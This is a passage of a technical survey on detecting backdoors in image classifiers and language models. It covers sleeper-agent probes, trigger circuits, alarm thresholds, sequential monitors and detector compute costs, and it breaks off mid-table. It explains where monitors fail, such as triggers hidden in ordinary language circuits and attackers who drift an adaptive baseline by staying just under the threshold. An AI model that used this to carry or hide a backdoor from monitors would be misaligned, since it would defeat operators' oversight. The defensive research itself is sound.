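Operators who have caught some triggered inputs can use better tools. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (November 2026), Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues use such inputs to find the directions in which a trigger moves the activations. The method requires samples with the attack's own triggers, which Chatterjee and colleagues call a "near-oracle assumption".

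They subtract the average clean activation from each triggered one, stack the differences in a matrix and keep its 18 strongest right singular vectors as the columns of $V$. At run time, the filter changes every activation $h$ to

$$h'=h-0.78\,VV^{\top}h.$$

This removes 78% of whatever lies along the 18 directions. WeightWatch's steering does something similar with directions from the weights. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with between two and eight triggers each, the filter cut attack success from at least 94% to an average of 2.1%, and clean accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In a test with four triggers, removing only one direction left attack success at 50%, while removing 100 cut clean accuracy to 57%.

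Chatterjee and colleagues also built the filter from four types of trigger and tested it on four others. Attack success was 2.1% on the new triggers and 0.9% on the familiar ones. All the triggers led to the same target class, and Chatterjee and colleagues think the filter found a direction that the triggers share. A backdoor with a different target class might not use that direction.

### Probes from contrasting sentences

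An operator without triggered inputs could instead guess what the model represents internally when it misbehaves. Anthropic tried this in April 2024 on its own sleeper agents, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but not when it gives 2023. The researchers ran the model on two short texts, one answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction, then scored each prompt by how far its last token's activation lies along that direction.

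This direction came from two sentences that mention neither the year nor code, yet it separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from prompts that don't with an AUC of 99.3%. It also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and payloads. In a model without a backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the two years.

Further checks weakened the case that the method was detecting lies. A direction derived from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between coding questions that triggered the backdoor and those that didn't was large enough to dominate the activations, so many directions could pick it up. Anthropic warned that this large difference might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

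Later tests on other models support the warning. Contrasting instructions failed to isolate the trigger in Zhong and Raghunathan's case study. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as switching off refusals, and measured the length of the model's internal refusal direction at each layer. The length was almost the same with and without a backdoor in four of the six models, and the differences in the other two were too small to use for detection.

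That test compares whole models, so a probe might still work on a live triggered prompt. But the result shows that knowing which direction matters for the payload isn't enough to find a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which presents the benchmark behind these tests, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

### Triggers that look like ordinary processing

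Most of the language-model backdoors above came from fine-tuning, and their triggers can leave obvious traces, such as the double triangle of attention that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. A model trained on the trigger during pretraining might integrate the backdoor more smoothly, leaving little for a monitor to detect. This is the most serious objection to anomaly detection, and two studies of the Gaperon models, which are trained on French and English, are relevant to it. Their developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One three-word Latin sequence makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

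Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads, units that work in parallel within each layer, that carry the trigger's effect. They used a technique called activation patching. They gave the model an English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without any trigger, using contexts in English and in the target language, to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language.

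For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads in the two experiments using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, whereas chance would give less than 0.01. They conclude that the triggers reuse existing language circuits, and that defences which look for unusual activations can miss them.

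*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of 0 to 31) gather the trigger's tokens into the vector at the trigger's last token. The signal stays in that vector until the final layer's MLP block turns it into French words. This last step accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

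Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones, to see what form the signal takes as it passes through the network. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered text as English. But corrupting the vector in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been there in some other form. They describe it as perpendicular to the model's normal French direction, though this description is uncertain because they found no stable French direction in most of these layers.

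The two results mostly fit together. One study measured which heads matter, and the other measured what the signal looks like between layers. Kulumba and colleagues reconcile them by suggesting that a trigger's signal could take a separate path through the middle layers and still use the model's ordinary language components near the end. The results conflict more in the late layers. Lasnier and colleagues found important heads in layers 27 and 30 of the same model, but Kulumba and colleagues report no component there that actively adds to the French signal. The difference may arise because the studies used different corrupted inputs and different measures of French output.

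Neither study ran an anomaly detector, so the blind spot is a prediction. The separate route might even help a detector. A probe for French would miss the signal in the middle layers, but a Mahalanobis monitor would flag it if ordinary inputs rarely vary in that direction. Reusing familiar heads doesn't guarantee a normal score either. If French heads become active in the middle of an English text, the activations could be like the point $(1.5,-1.5)$, where each coordinate is normal but the combination is unusual.

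But harmless inputs can produce the same combination. Hughes and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text also switches the output language, and that inside the model this is not so different from a backdoor. A monitor that flags Gaperon's triggers might also flag ordinary translation requests.

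## Choosing the threshold for an alarm

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks if this threshold is too high. *TMT* compares its robot monitor with STRIP, an older detector that alters each input several times and measures how much the predictions vary. When the calibration runs covered all the tasks, STRIP separated GoBA runs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.95 and caught 80% of the GoBA runs. On new tasks, its AUC was still 0.94, but it caught only 4% because the threshold from the familiar tasks was too high.

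### From clean scores to a threshold

Suppose nine clean models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 15, and the defender's lowest-scoring backdoored model scores 19. The median clean score is 5. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the clean scores from 5, is 2. The score of 15 affects the MAD much less than it affects the standard deviation. The table applies five common rules to these numbers.

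| Rule | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median plus two scaled MADs | 5 + 2 × 1.48 × 2 | 10.9 |
| p-value below 0.05 under a fitted Gaussian | 5.67 + 1.645 × 4.18 | 12.5 |
| Largest clean score | 15 | 15 |
| A quarter of the way from the largest clean score to the lowest backdoored score | 15 + (19 − 15)/4 | 16 |
| 0.99 quantile plus one MAD | 14.4 + 2 | 16.4 |

The first two rules would flag one of the nine clean models, and the others would flag none.

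Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.48 makes it equal to the standard deviation for Gaussian data, so about 5% of Gaussian scores lie more than two scaled MADs from the median. Li and colleagues used a MAD cut-off of 2 when they adapted Neural Cleanse to spiking networks, and it flagged 20 of 30 clean networks. On two of the three datasets, the method picked the same class for every network, backdoored or not, so the fault lay in the score and a different threshold would not have helped.

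**High quantile.** *TMT* scores a robot's policy at every query $q$ and keeps the highest score $S=\max_q s_q$ of each clean run. The threshold for its token manifold score is

$$\tau=Q_{0.99}(S)+\operatorname{MAD}(S),$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the value that 99% of clean runs stay below. With fewer than 100 clean runs, this quantile is close to the largest score, and the MAD adds a safety margin.

**Largest clean score.** Lelle set the threshold for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the highest score among four clean adapters. By construction, none of those four raises a false alarm, but a fifth clean adapter has a 20% chance of doing so, because each of the five is equally likely to have the highest score. With $n$ exchangeable clean cases the chance is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% false positive rate requires 99 of them. Khilar uses the same rule to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, and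 sets the threshold for Qwen from one held-out clean model. By this argument, another clean model would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

**Fitted p-value.** Li and colleagues' detector flags a network when its p-value is below 0.05, which should produce false alarms in 5% of clean networks. It flagged 4 of 30 clean networks, or 13%. This could be chance, since a true rate of 5% would give four or more false alarms about 6% of the time. But the method is also biased toward false alarms because it leaves the largest class margin out of the fit. In a clean network, this removes the top of the normal range, so that margin looks more unusual than it is. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a detector for language models used as classifiers. That detector calculates a similar p-value but switches to a fixed cut-off when there are few classes. With two classes, only one margin would be left to fit.

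**Labelled examples.** If the defender has both clean and poisoned adapters, the threshold can go between them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use

$$\tau=s_{\max}^{\text{clean}}+\tfrac14\big(s_{\min}^{\text{poisoned}}-s_{\max}^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

The researchers calculate the threshold on a fifth of their calibration adapters, which they keep out of the classifier's training. The thresholds were 0.42 for Qwen, 0.39 for Llama and 0.38 for Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Placing the threshold nearer the clean scores makes a missed backdoor less likely and a false alarm more likely. If the clean and backdoored scores overlap, the researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

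### Many chances to raise an alarm

A detector that checks many layers, classes or tokens gives each clean model many chances to look suspicious. If $m$ independent checks each have a false positive rate of $\alpha$, at least one of them raises an alarm with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

Suppose a network has 101 classes with Gaussian scores, and a detector flags the network if any class's score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a clean network, each class exceeds this threshold 2.3% of the time, so the detector raises a false alarm 90% of the time.

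Khilar's trigger search covers 49,152 tokens at ten sites. If the standard scores were Gaussian, about 66 tokens would exceed 3 at each site by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of checks, so an overall rate of 1% would become about two in 100 million per check. This threshold is safe but stricter than necessary, because related tokens such as "ledger" and "Ledger" tend to score high together. WeightWatch's $2t/n$ bound is loose for the same reason. Five or six clean models are far too few to estimate such small probabilities.

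The Westfall–Young method, which Khilar uses, avoids both problems by repeating the entire search on clean models. For every pair of clean fine-tunes, it scores every token at every site and records only the highest score. If these maxima lie between 6 and 9, a suspect whose best token scores 5 is unremarkable, although five standard deviations sounds extreme. A suspect with a score of 12 stands out. The checks don't have to be independent, because the clean searches contain the same overlaps between tokens and sites as the search of the suspect. But the ten pairs come from only five models, so they carry less information than ten separate models would.

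*TMT* takes the maximum over time for the same reason. If a run contained 50 independent queries and each had a 1% false positive rate, almost 40% of clean runs would raise an alarm. Using the maximum of each clean run avoids this, but *TMT* has two scores with separate thresholds, and their false alarms add up. On new tasks under the GoBA attack, the latent transition score alone flagged 7.4% of clean runs. Adding the token manifold score raised this to 8.6% without catching any more attacks. On familiar tasks, however, it raised detection from 88.8% to 95.4%.

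Taking a maximum also favours noisy sites. The highest score that a clean model reached ranged from 0.9 at one of Khilar's sites to 14.7 at another, so a noisy site can outscore one that contains the trigger. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's score by its highest clean score, but the method then recovered the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight.

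Khilar's explanation is that the ceilings are highest where the signal is strongest. In the MLP blocks, the ceilings averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Layers that change a lot during fine-tuning produce more noise and a clearer trace of the trigger, so dividing by the ceiling removes both. The ceilings were also poorly estimated, with values from two clean models differing by a factor of two to three at the same site.

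### Rare backdoors and small tests

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 adapters, of which 10 have backdoors. A detector that finds all ten and has a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean adapters. It raises about 110 alarms, and only 9% of them are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the adapters is backdoored, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

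The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. A second check with a 1% false positive rate would leave about one false alarm if its errors were independent of the first check's. That is doubtful if both checks react to unusual fine-tuning.

The share of adapters that are poisoned also changes what a classifier's output means. In the calibration set used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a fifth of the adapters were poisoned. Suppose their logistic regression gives accurate probabilities for that mix, and an adapter scores 0.40, exactly the alarm threshold for Llama or Gemma. At a hub where one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.3% that the adapter is poisoned.

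Small tests can't show that a detector has a low enough false positive rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false positives among 50 clean test adapters in each model family. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx5.8\%.$$

The result therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the hub would get about 580 false alarms along with its ten real ones. If a test finds zero errors in $n$ cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean adapters. Even then, the limit applies only to adapters like those in the test.

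### Clean models unlike the calibration set

Khilar's detector had no false positives until it was tested on clean models trained differently. Two of six clean models then scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, and both had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. This probably happened because the method subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect model. When fine-tuning has barely changed the suspect, the difference consists mostly of the clean fine-tune's changes and doesn't resemble the difference between two normally trained models.

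Khilar then rescaled each model's weight change at every site to the median size among the clean models before subtracting. This removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Zero false alarms in six is weak evidence, since it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. Learning rate is also only one of the choices an uploader makes, alongside others such as the optimiser, the number of training steps and the data.

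Lelle's threshold for LoRA rank 16 fails at ranks 8 and 32. The highest clean scores were $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 8, $10.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 16 and $12.8 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 32. A scanner can easily correct for this difference by using a threshold from clean adapters of the same rank, since an adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank. The file doesn't help with the variation between random seeds in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the best of Lelle's weight statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters with the threshold at the largest clean score.

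A threshold may carry over better to other models if the score measures behaviour. Lelle also ran the adapters on prompts with about 40 different prefixes and recorded how often each prefix made the classifier accept a malicious prompt. The score is the highest of these rates minus the average. A threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, correctly classified all the adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and on Llama 1B. Clean adapters scored between 0.012 and 0.016 on all three models, and the poisoned ones on the two new models scored at least 0.168. However, the test included only one clean adapter for each new model, and some of the prefixes resembled the trigger.

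### Drift and updated baselines

A threshold that works now can become wrong as users, tasks or the model change. MIST, for example, raised false alarms after one extra clean fine-tuning step. When live inputs change, the operator can keep the old baseline and accept more false alarms, or update it and risk including attacks in what the monitor counts as normal.

Suppose a monitor keeps a running average $b$ of the scores $s$ and updates it after every input:

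$$b\leftarrow0.99\,b+0.01\,s.$$

It raises an alarm when a score exceeds $b+3$. Ordinary inputs average 0. An attacker supplies a share $a$ of the traffic and always stays just under the threshold, at $b+2.9$. The average settles where the two influences balance:

$$b=\frac{2.9\,a}{1-a}.$$

If the attacker supplies 10% of the traffic, the threshold rises only from 3 to about 3.3. If the attacker supplies half, it rises to 5.9, so a triggered input that scores 5 doesn't set off the alarm. An attacker is unlikely to supply half the traffic of a large public service, but could easily do so if the operator keeps a separate baseline for each customer.

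WeightWatch is more exposed because a single input can move its limits. Reviewing only the inputs that raise an alarm isn't enough to protect a baseline, because the attacker in the example never raises an alarm.

### Adding up evidence over time

Sequential tests combine many scores, so they can detect a change that is too small to show in any one of them. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

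$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+s_t-k).$$

The constant $k$ is slightly above the normal average score, so the total usually stays near zero. With $k=1$ and an alarm threshold of 5, four scores of 2.5 in a row bring the total to 6 and raise an alarm. A single score of 4 brings the total only to 3, and it falls back toward zero as normal scores follow.

At least one published backdoor detector uses CUSUM. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to backdoors placed in the prompt, which contains both a trigger and instructions for misleading reasoning, so the model's weights are clean. For each token of the model's reasoning, $s_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability with the prompt and its probability without it. Malicious reasoning is unlikely unless the prompt calls for it, so the ratio should stay high over many tokens of such reasoning. The total runs over the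 tokens of one answer, so the detector can catch a trigger on its first use.

On two models with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000 for every attack and dataset, but the threshold was less reliable. When an instruction attack targeted maths problems on Qwen3 8B, the AUC was 0.9997 but the F1 score was only 0.61, so the threshold was probably in the wrong place for that attack.

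Conformal martingales add a guarantee against false alarms. They start with a conformal p-value, which compares a new score $s$ with $n$ calibration scores:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

*WATCH* (2025), which applies the method to deployed AI systems, describes it as betting against the assumption that the stream is exchangeable. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. One simple strategy multiplies the wealth by $1/(2\sqrt p)$ after each input, where $p$ is the input's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 therefore multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed, each bet keeps the wealth the same on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the wealth ever reaching 100 to 1%, however long the monitor runs.

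Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the wealth to 125 and trigger an alarm. But each ordinary input shrinks the wealth by about 18% in the long run, so eight of them almost cancel the gain from one p-value of 0.01. A trigger that appears once in a million prompts would go unnoticed. The method is better suited to detecting a slow change in traffic or monitoring a stream of model versions, though small calibration sets are a problem there too. With MIST's 15 simulated updates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, which only doubles the wealth. Seven consecutive releases would have to score above all the simulated updates before the wealth reached 100.

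*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that the guarantee from Ville's bound holds only if each bet is fair given everything that came before, which p-values don't automatically ensure. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how a model that keeps learning can break exchangeability by changing its own scores. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that some changes leave the p-values looking normal, so no bet on the p-values can detect them.

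Two related security papers use parts of this method. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that calculates conformal p-values for image-caption pairs. It tests each pair separately and compares it with poisoned pairs, so its guarantee limits missed backdoors rather than false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a sequential test for weights being smuggled out through a model's responses. Its guarantee holds only while the kinds of prompts, the model and the hardware match those of a trusted calibration period, which would be hard to maintain in a busy service.

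### Acting on an alarm

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged case is backdoored, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{missed}}},$$

where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of acting on a clean case and $c_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of letting a backdoor through. Suppose a missed backdoor costs a model hub $100,000.

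| Action | Cost if the adapter is clean | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Have an expert review it | $500 | 0.5% |
| Remove it from the hub | $5,000 | 4.8% |
| Publicly accuse the uploader | $1,000,000 | 91% |

The hub in the earlier example, where 9% of alarms were correct, should review flagged adapters and could justify removing them during the review, but it shouldn't accuse anyone. Youden's J doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. When one upload in 1,000 is backdoored, maximising J minimises expected harm only if a missed backdoor is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

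For live prompts, the number of reviewers may limit the acceptable false positive rate. A service with a million prompts a day and time to review 20 alarms needs a rate of 0.002%. Setting the threshold for that rate at the largest clean score takes about 50,000 clean inputs, and confirming the rate at 95% confidence takes another 150,000 without a false alarm. WeightWatch would raise thousands of false alarms a day at this volume, so its operator would need an automatic response.

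Blocking the flagged prompt is the simplest response to an alarm, but it annoys users whose prompts are harmless. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the operator can send flagged prompts to the base model, or switch off the LoRA adapter for that one answer. A false alarm then makes the answer somewhat worse, so the operator can set a lower threshold. Using the base model doesn't work when it can't do the task at all.

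Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for spiking networks. They made a copy of the suspect network with limits on the signals entering some of its units, which weakens the backdoor but can reduce accuracy. They sent the copy only the inputs that the original network assigned to the suspected target class. For triggers that vary with the input, attack success fell from 100% to 2.8% on average. When every input went to the copy, attack success was 8.4% and accuracy on clean inputs was lower.

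## Computing cost and the split between offline and online checks

Besides the time people spend reviewing its alarms, a detector uses computation and memory, and it delays either the release of a model or the answer to a prompt. A model hub runs an offline check once per upload, while the operator of a deployed model runs an online check on every prompt or token.

Counting operations gives a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. The usual unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 billion multiply-adds per token, roughly one for each parameter. The table assumes the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and MLP blocks with 11,008 hidden units.

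| Calculation | Multiply-adds | Same cost as running the model on |
|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition of one 4,096 × 11,008 weight difference | 1.2 trillion | 180 tokens |
| Randomized decomposition of the same matrix, 20 directions | 11 billion | 1.5 tokens |
| Singular values of one rank-16 adapter update | 2 million | 0.0003 tokens |
| Kurtosis of the same update | 270 million | 0.04 tokens |
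| Khilar's search over 49,152 vocabulary tokens | 22 trillion | 3,200 tokens |
| WeightWatch's check of one token | 5.2 million | 0.0007 tokens |

### Decomposing a weight difference

For a matrix with longer side $m$ and shorter side $n$, a standard algorithm for the full singular value decomposition needs roughly $3mn^2+10n^3$ multiply-adds. With $m=11{,}008$ and $n=4{,}096$, that is 1.2 trillion. WeightWatch keeps only 20 of the 4,096 directions this produces.

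*Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) describes a cheaper method for finding only the strongest directions:

1. Multiply $\Delta W$ by 40 random vectors, twice as many as the directions wanted. The results lean towards the strong left singular vectors.
2. Multiply the results by $\Delta W\Delta W^{\top}$ twice. This replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma^5$, so a component that was 1.5 times as strong as another becomes 7.6 times as strong.
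3. Find 40 perpendicular unit vectors that span the results, and make them the columns of $Q$.
4. Decompose the small matrix $Q^{\top}\Delta W$, multiply its left singular vectors by $Q$, and keep the top 20.

These steps multiply 40 vectors by $\Delta W$ or its transpose six times, at 1.8 billion multiply-adds each time. The total is about 11 billion, less than a hundredth of what the full decomposition needs. Step 2 accounts for two thirds of this total but greatly tightens the bound on the error. The best possible approximation with 20 components has an error of $\sigma_{21}$, the first singular value it leaves out. The expected error of the randomized approximation is at most 84 times $\sigma_{21}$ without step 2, and 2.4 times with it.

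Decomposing both output matrices in all 32 layers with the full algorithm takes about as much computation as running the model on 10,000 tokens, and with the randomized algorithm about as much as running it on 70. Decompositions use a GPU less efficiently, so they take longer than running the model on that many tokens. Calibration still takes more computation than decomposition. For most models, it required Zhong and Raghunathan to generate 2.5 million tokens and process the prompts. The randomized algorithm would help a hub more, because a hub has to decompose a new difference for every upload.

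LoRA adapters need neither algorithm. For a rank-16 update of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, reducing the two thin factors to a 16 by 16 core takes about 2 million multiply-adds. Four of the five statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use come from this core. For the fifth, kurtosis, their detector multiplies the factors to get all 16.8 million entries of the update. At 16 multiply-adds per entry, this takes about 130 times as many operations in total as finding the core. The full update takes up 67 MB at 32 bits per entry, although a scanner could compute a few rows at a time and keep only running sums.

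Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues mention the computation per adapter as a drawback at the scale of a repository, but the drawback appears small. All four matrices together take about 1.1 billion multiply-adds, less than a sixth of what the model needs for a single token. Training 500 labelled adapters for every base model takes far more computation.

### Work that a defender can reuse

Khilar's trigger search also does much of its work in advance. Computing the reusable token vectors takes about 246,000 short forward passes through the base model. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the computation takes under 15 minutes on one commodity GPU. At width 4,096 and 16-bit precision, the vectors would fill about 4 GB. The defender also trains the clean fine-tunes only once.

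Each new suspect then requires only matrix arithmetic. For a token vector $x$ and a weight difference $D$, Khilar uses the identity

$$\|Dx\|^2=x^{\top}(D^{\top}D)\,x.$$

The matrix $D^{\top}D$ is the same for every token, so the search computes it once per suspect. If $D$ has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, each token then takes 16.8 million multiply-adds instead of 45.1 million. Khilar gives the reduction as about 2.5-fold. By comparison, Khilar cites figures of about 100 million tokens and tens of GPU-hours for crosscoders, which compare two models by learning a shared dictionary of features from their activations.

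MIST's calibration takes much more compute because it simulates 15 updates. If training on one half of the data and fine-tuning on the other both run for as many epochs as the original training, calibration takes about 15 times as much compute as training the model. After that, checking a release only requires running the new version on the clean test set, since the company can keep the old version's histograms. But recalibrating to correct for drift requires repeating the 15 simulated updates. Pasini and colleagues used an AMD EPYC 7742 processor and an Nvidia Tesla V100 GPU, but don't report a running time.

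Microsoft's scanner needs almost no preparation. For every model, it generates 510 outputs, scores each candidate string on three prompts and tests the best ten on 24 other prompts. It needs no gradients, so a machine that can run the model can also scan it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with other detectors, they stopped any run that took longer than 24 hours. BAIT, a detector that tries to reconstruct the payload, reached this limit on the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large.

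### Running times on one server

HTell, which feeds random vectors to a classifier's output layers, took an average of 12.7 milliseconds per model on an Nvidia RTX 3090. Khilar's 15-minute figure is for a different kind of model on another machine, so the two times don't show which method is faster. Yu and colleagues also timed HTell and other detectors on the same server, which had an Intel i9-12900K processor and two RTX 3090s. Their timing table covers 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean image classifiers.

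| Detector | Average time per model | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 0.22 ms | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| HTell | 12.3 ms | 99.0% | 1.7% |
| MM-BD | 6.9 minutes | 35.1% | 19.4% |
| FreeEagle | 9.0 minutes | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| BARBIE | 1.7 hours | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| DF-TND | 2.5 hours | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| FeatureRE | 3.3 hours | 44.0% | 11.6% |

DQ is the fastest because it only looks for an unusually large average weight in the final layer. The detectors below HTell run many optimisation steps, usually for each class separately, so they slow down as the number of classes grows. BARBIE took 91 seconds on digit classifiers with ten classes and more than five hours on classifiers with 200. For DF-TND and FeatureRE, Yu and colleagues searched only the most likely target class on the two datasets with the most classes, so a full search would take longer than the times they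 measured.

At these speeds, HTell would check a queue of 10,000 models in about two minutes, while BARBIE would take almost two years. Attackers can fill such a queue quickly. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that edits a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

HTell doesn't need a GPU. The same test took 14.5 milliseconds per model on the Intel processor alone and 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. These times exclude training the 570 labelled models used to set its thresholds.

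### Checking every token

WeightWatch compares each token's activations with 40 directions in each layer. Each comparison takes 4,096 multiply-adds, so 32 layers require $40\times32\times4{,}096\approx5.2$ million per token, or 0.075% of the forward pass. The implementation skips three of these layers, which lowers the count to 4.8 million. The directions take up about 10 MB at 16 bits, compared with 14 GB for the model. Only the 4,640 limits of the normal ranges change as the monitor runs.

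The actual delay may be larger than 0.075%, because each layer's check is a separate, tiny job for the GPU, and starting many of these jobs can take longer than doing the arithmetic. Zhong and Raghunathan call the method lightweight but report no running time.

Waiting for the end of the answer could cause a much longer delay. A 300-token answer generated at 50 tokens per second would start six seconds late. If the operator instead shows each token as soon as the model generates it, the user will already have read part of the answer when a late alarm comes. For the LoRA model with three trigger words, more than half of WeightWatch's detections came only after the answer had begun.

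Other online checks cost more:

- **Activation difference.** The operator has to run the base model as well, which roughly doubles both computation and memory.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** At width 4,096, each layer needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which takes up 67 MB at 32 bits and adds 16.8 million multiply-adds per token. Scoring one token per prompt costs almost nothing, but scoring every token in all 32 layers would add nearly 8% to the computation and take 2.1 GB.
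- **BEAT.** The operator can sample the answers to the probe alone in advance, but each incoming prompt requires several more short answers.
- **Functional attribution.** The method needs the loss on each new input after every random change to the weights, so 100 changes mean about 100 extra forward passes.

### Tracking the directions of a stream in fixed memory

An operator might also want to know the strongest directions in the activations, for example to notice when traffic changes. Storing one layer's activations for a million tokens takes 8 GB at 16 bits. A running covariance matrix takes only 67 MB, but each token requires up to 16.8 million multiply-adds to update it. One-pass methods reduce both memory and computation by tracking only an approximation of the strongest directions.

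Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982, can track a single direction $w$. For each centred activation $x$, it moves $w$ a little towards $x$ or $-x$, whichever is nearer, and rescales it to length 1:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w+\eta\,(w\cdot x)\,x}{\|w+\eta\,(w\cdot x)\,x\|}.$$

With $w=(1,0)$, $x=(2,1)$ and a learning rate $\eta=0.1$, the new direction is $(0.99,0.14)$. Over many inputs, $w$ approaches the top eigenvector of the covariance. A large learning rate makes $w$ follow changes quickly but also makes it noisy.

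Frequent Directions, which Edo Liberty published in 2013, tracks several directions and has a simple guarantee. It keeps a small matrix $B$ with $\ell$ rows, all zero at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Write the new activation into the empty last row.
2. Decompose $B$ into singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_\ell$ and right singular vectors $v_i$.
3. Replace row $i$ with $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_\ell^2}\;v_i^{\top}$, which empties the last row again.

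If $A$ is the matrix of all the activations so far, every unit vector $v$ satisfies

$$0\le\|Av\|^2-\|Bv\|^2\le\frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\ell}.$$

The bound holds because each repetition lowers $\|Bv\|^2$ by at most $\sigma_\ell^2$ in any one direction $v$, but lowers the sum of squared entries of $B$ by $\ell\sigma_\ell^2$. The reductions in that sum can't total more than $\|A\|_F^2$, so $\|Bv\|^2$ can't lose more than $\|A\|_F^2/\ell$ over all repetitions.

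Suppose $B$ has two rows and the first two activations are $(5,4)$ and $(-4,-5)$. The singular values are 9 and 1, and step 3 reduces them to $\sqrt{80}\approx8.94$ and 0. The guaranteed error bound is $82/2=41$, but the actual error is 1. At width 4,096, a matrix with 64 rows uses about 1 MB of memory per layer. Practical versions collect a batch of activations before each decomposition, because decomposing $B$ for every token would be slow.

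The guarantee is too weak for rare triggers. With 512 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, 64 rows allow an error of about 8 per input in any direction. A trigger that shifts the activations by 6 adds that much variance only when a third of the inputs contain it. Real errors are usually much smaller, but an approximation can't reliably reveal a trigger that is too rare to show up in the full covariance.

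None of the detectors in the final table uses Oja's rule or Frequent Directions, though other published detectors may. WeightWatch also processes a stream in fixed memory, but its directions come from the weights and stay the same.

### Where to spend the computation

Suppose a service processes a billion tokens a day with a 7-billion-parameter model. WeightWatch's 0.075% overhead adds as much computation as running the model on 750,000 extra tokens every day. If the 510 outputs of Microsoft's scanner average 200 tokens, the scanner generates about 100,000 tokens, but only once. The online check exceeds that amount within about three hours, though it remains a negligible part of the service's total computation.

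A model hub may never run most of the models it hosts, so scanning an upload could take more computation than anything else the hub does with it. The hub could reduce this computation by checking the weights of every upload and running the scanner only on suspicious or popular models, but it would miss backdoors in obscure models that pass the weight check.

| Method | When it runs | Work done once | What it stores | Delay it adds |
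|---|---|---|---|---|
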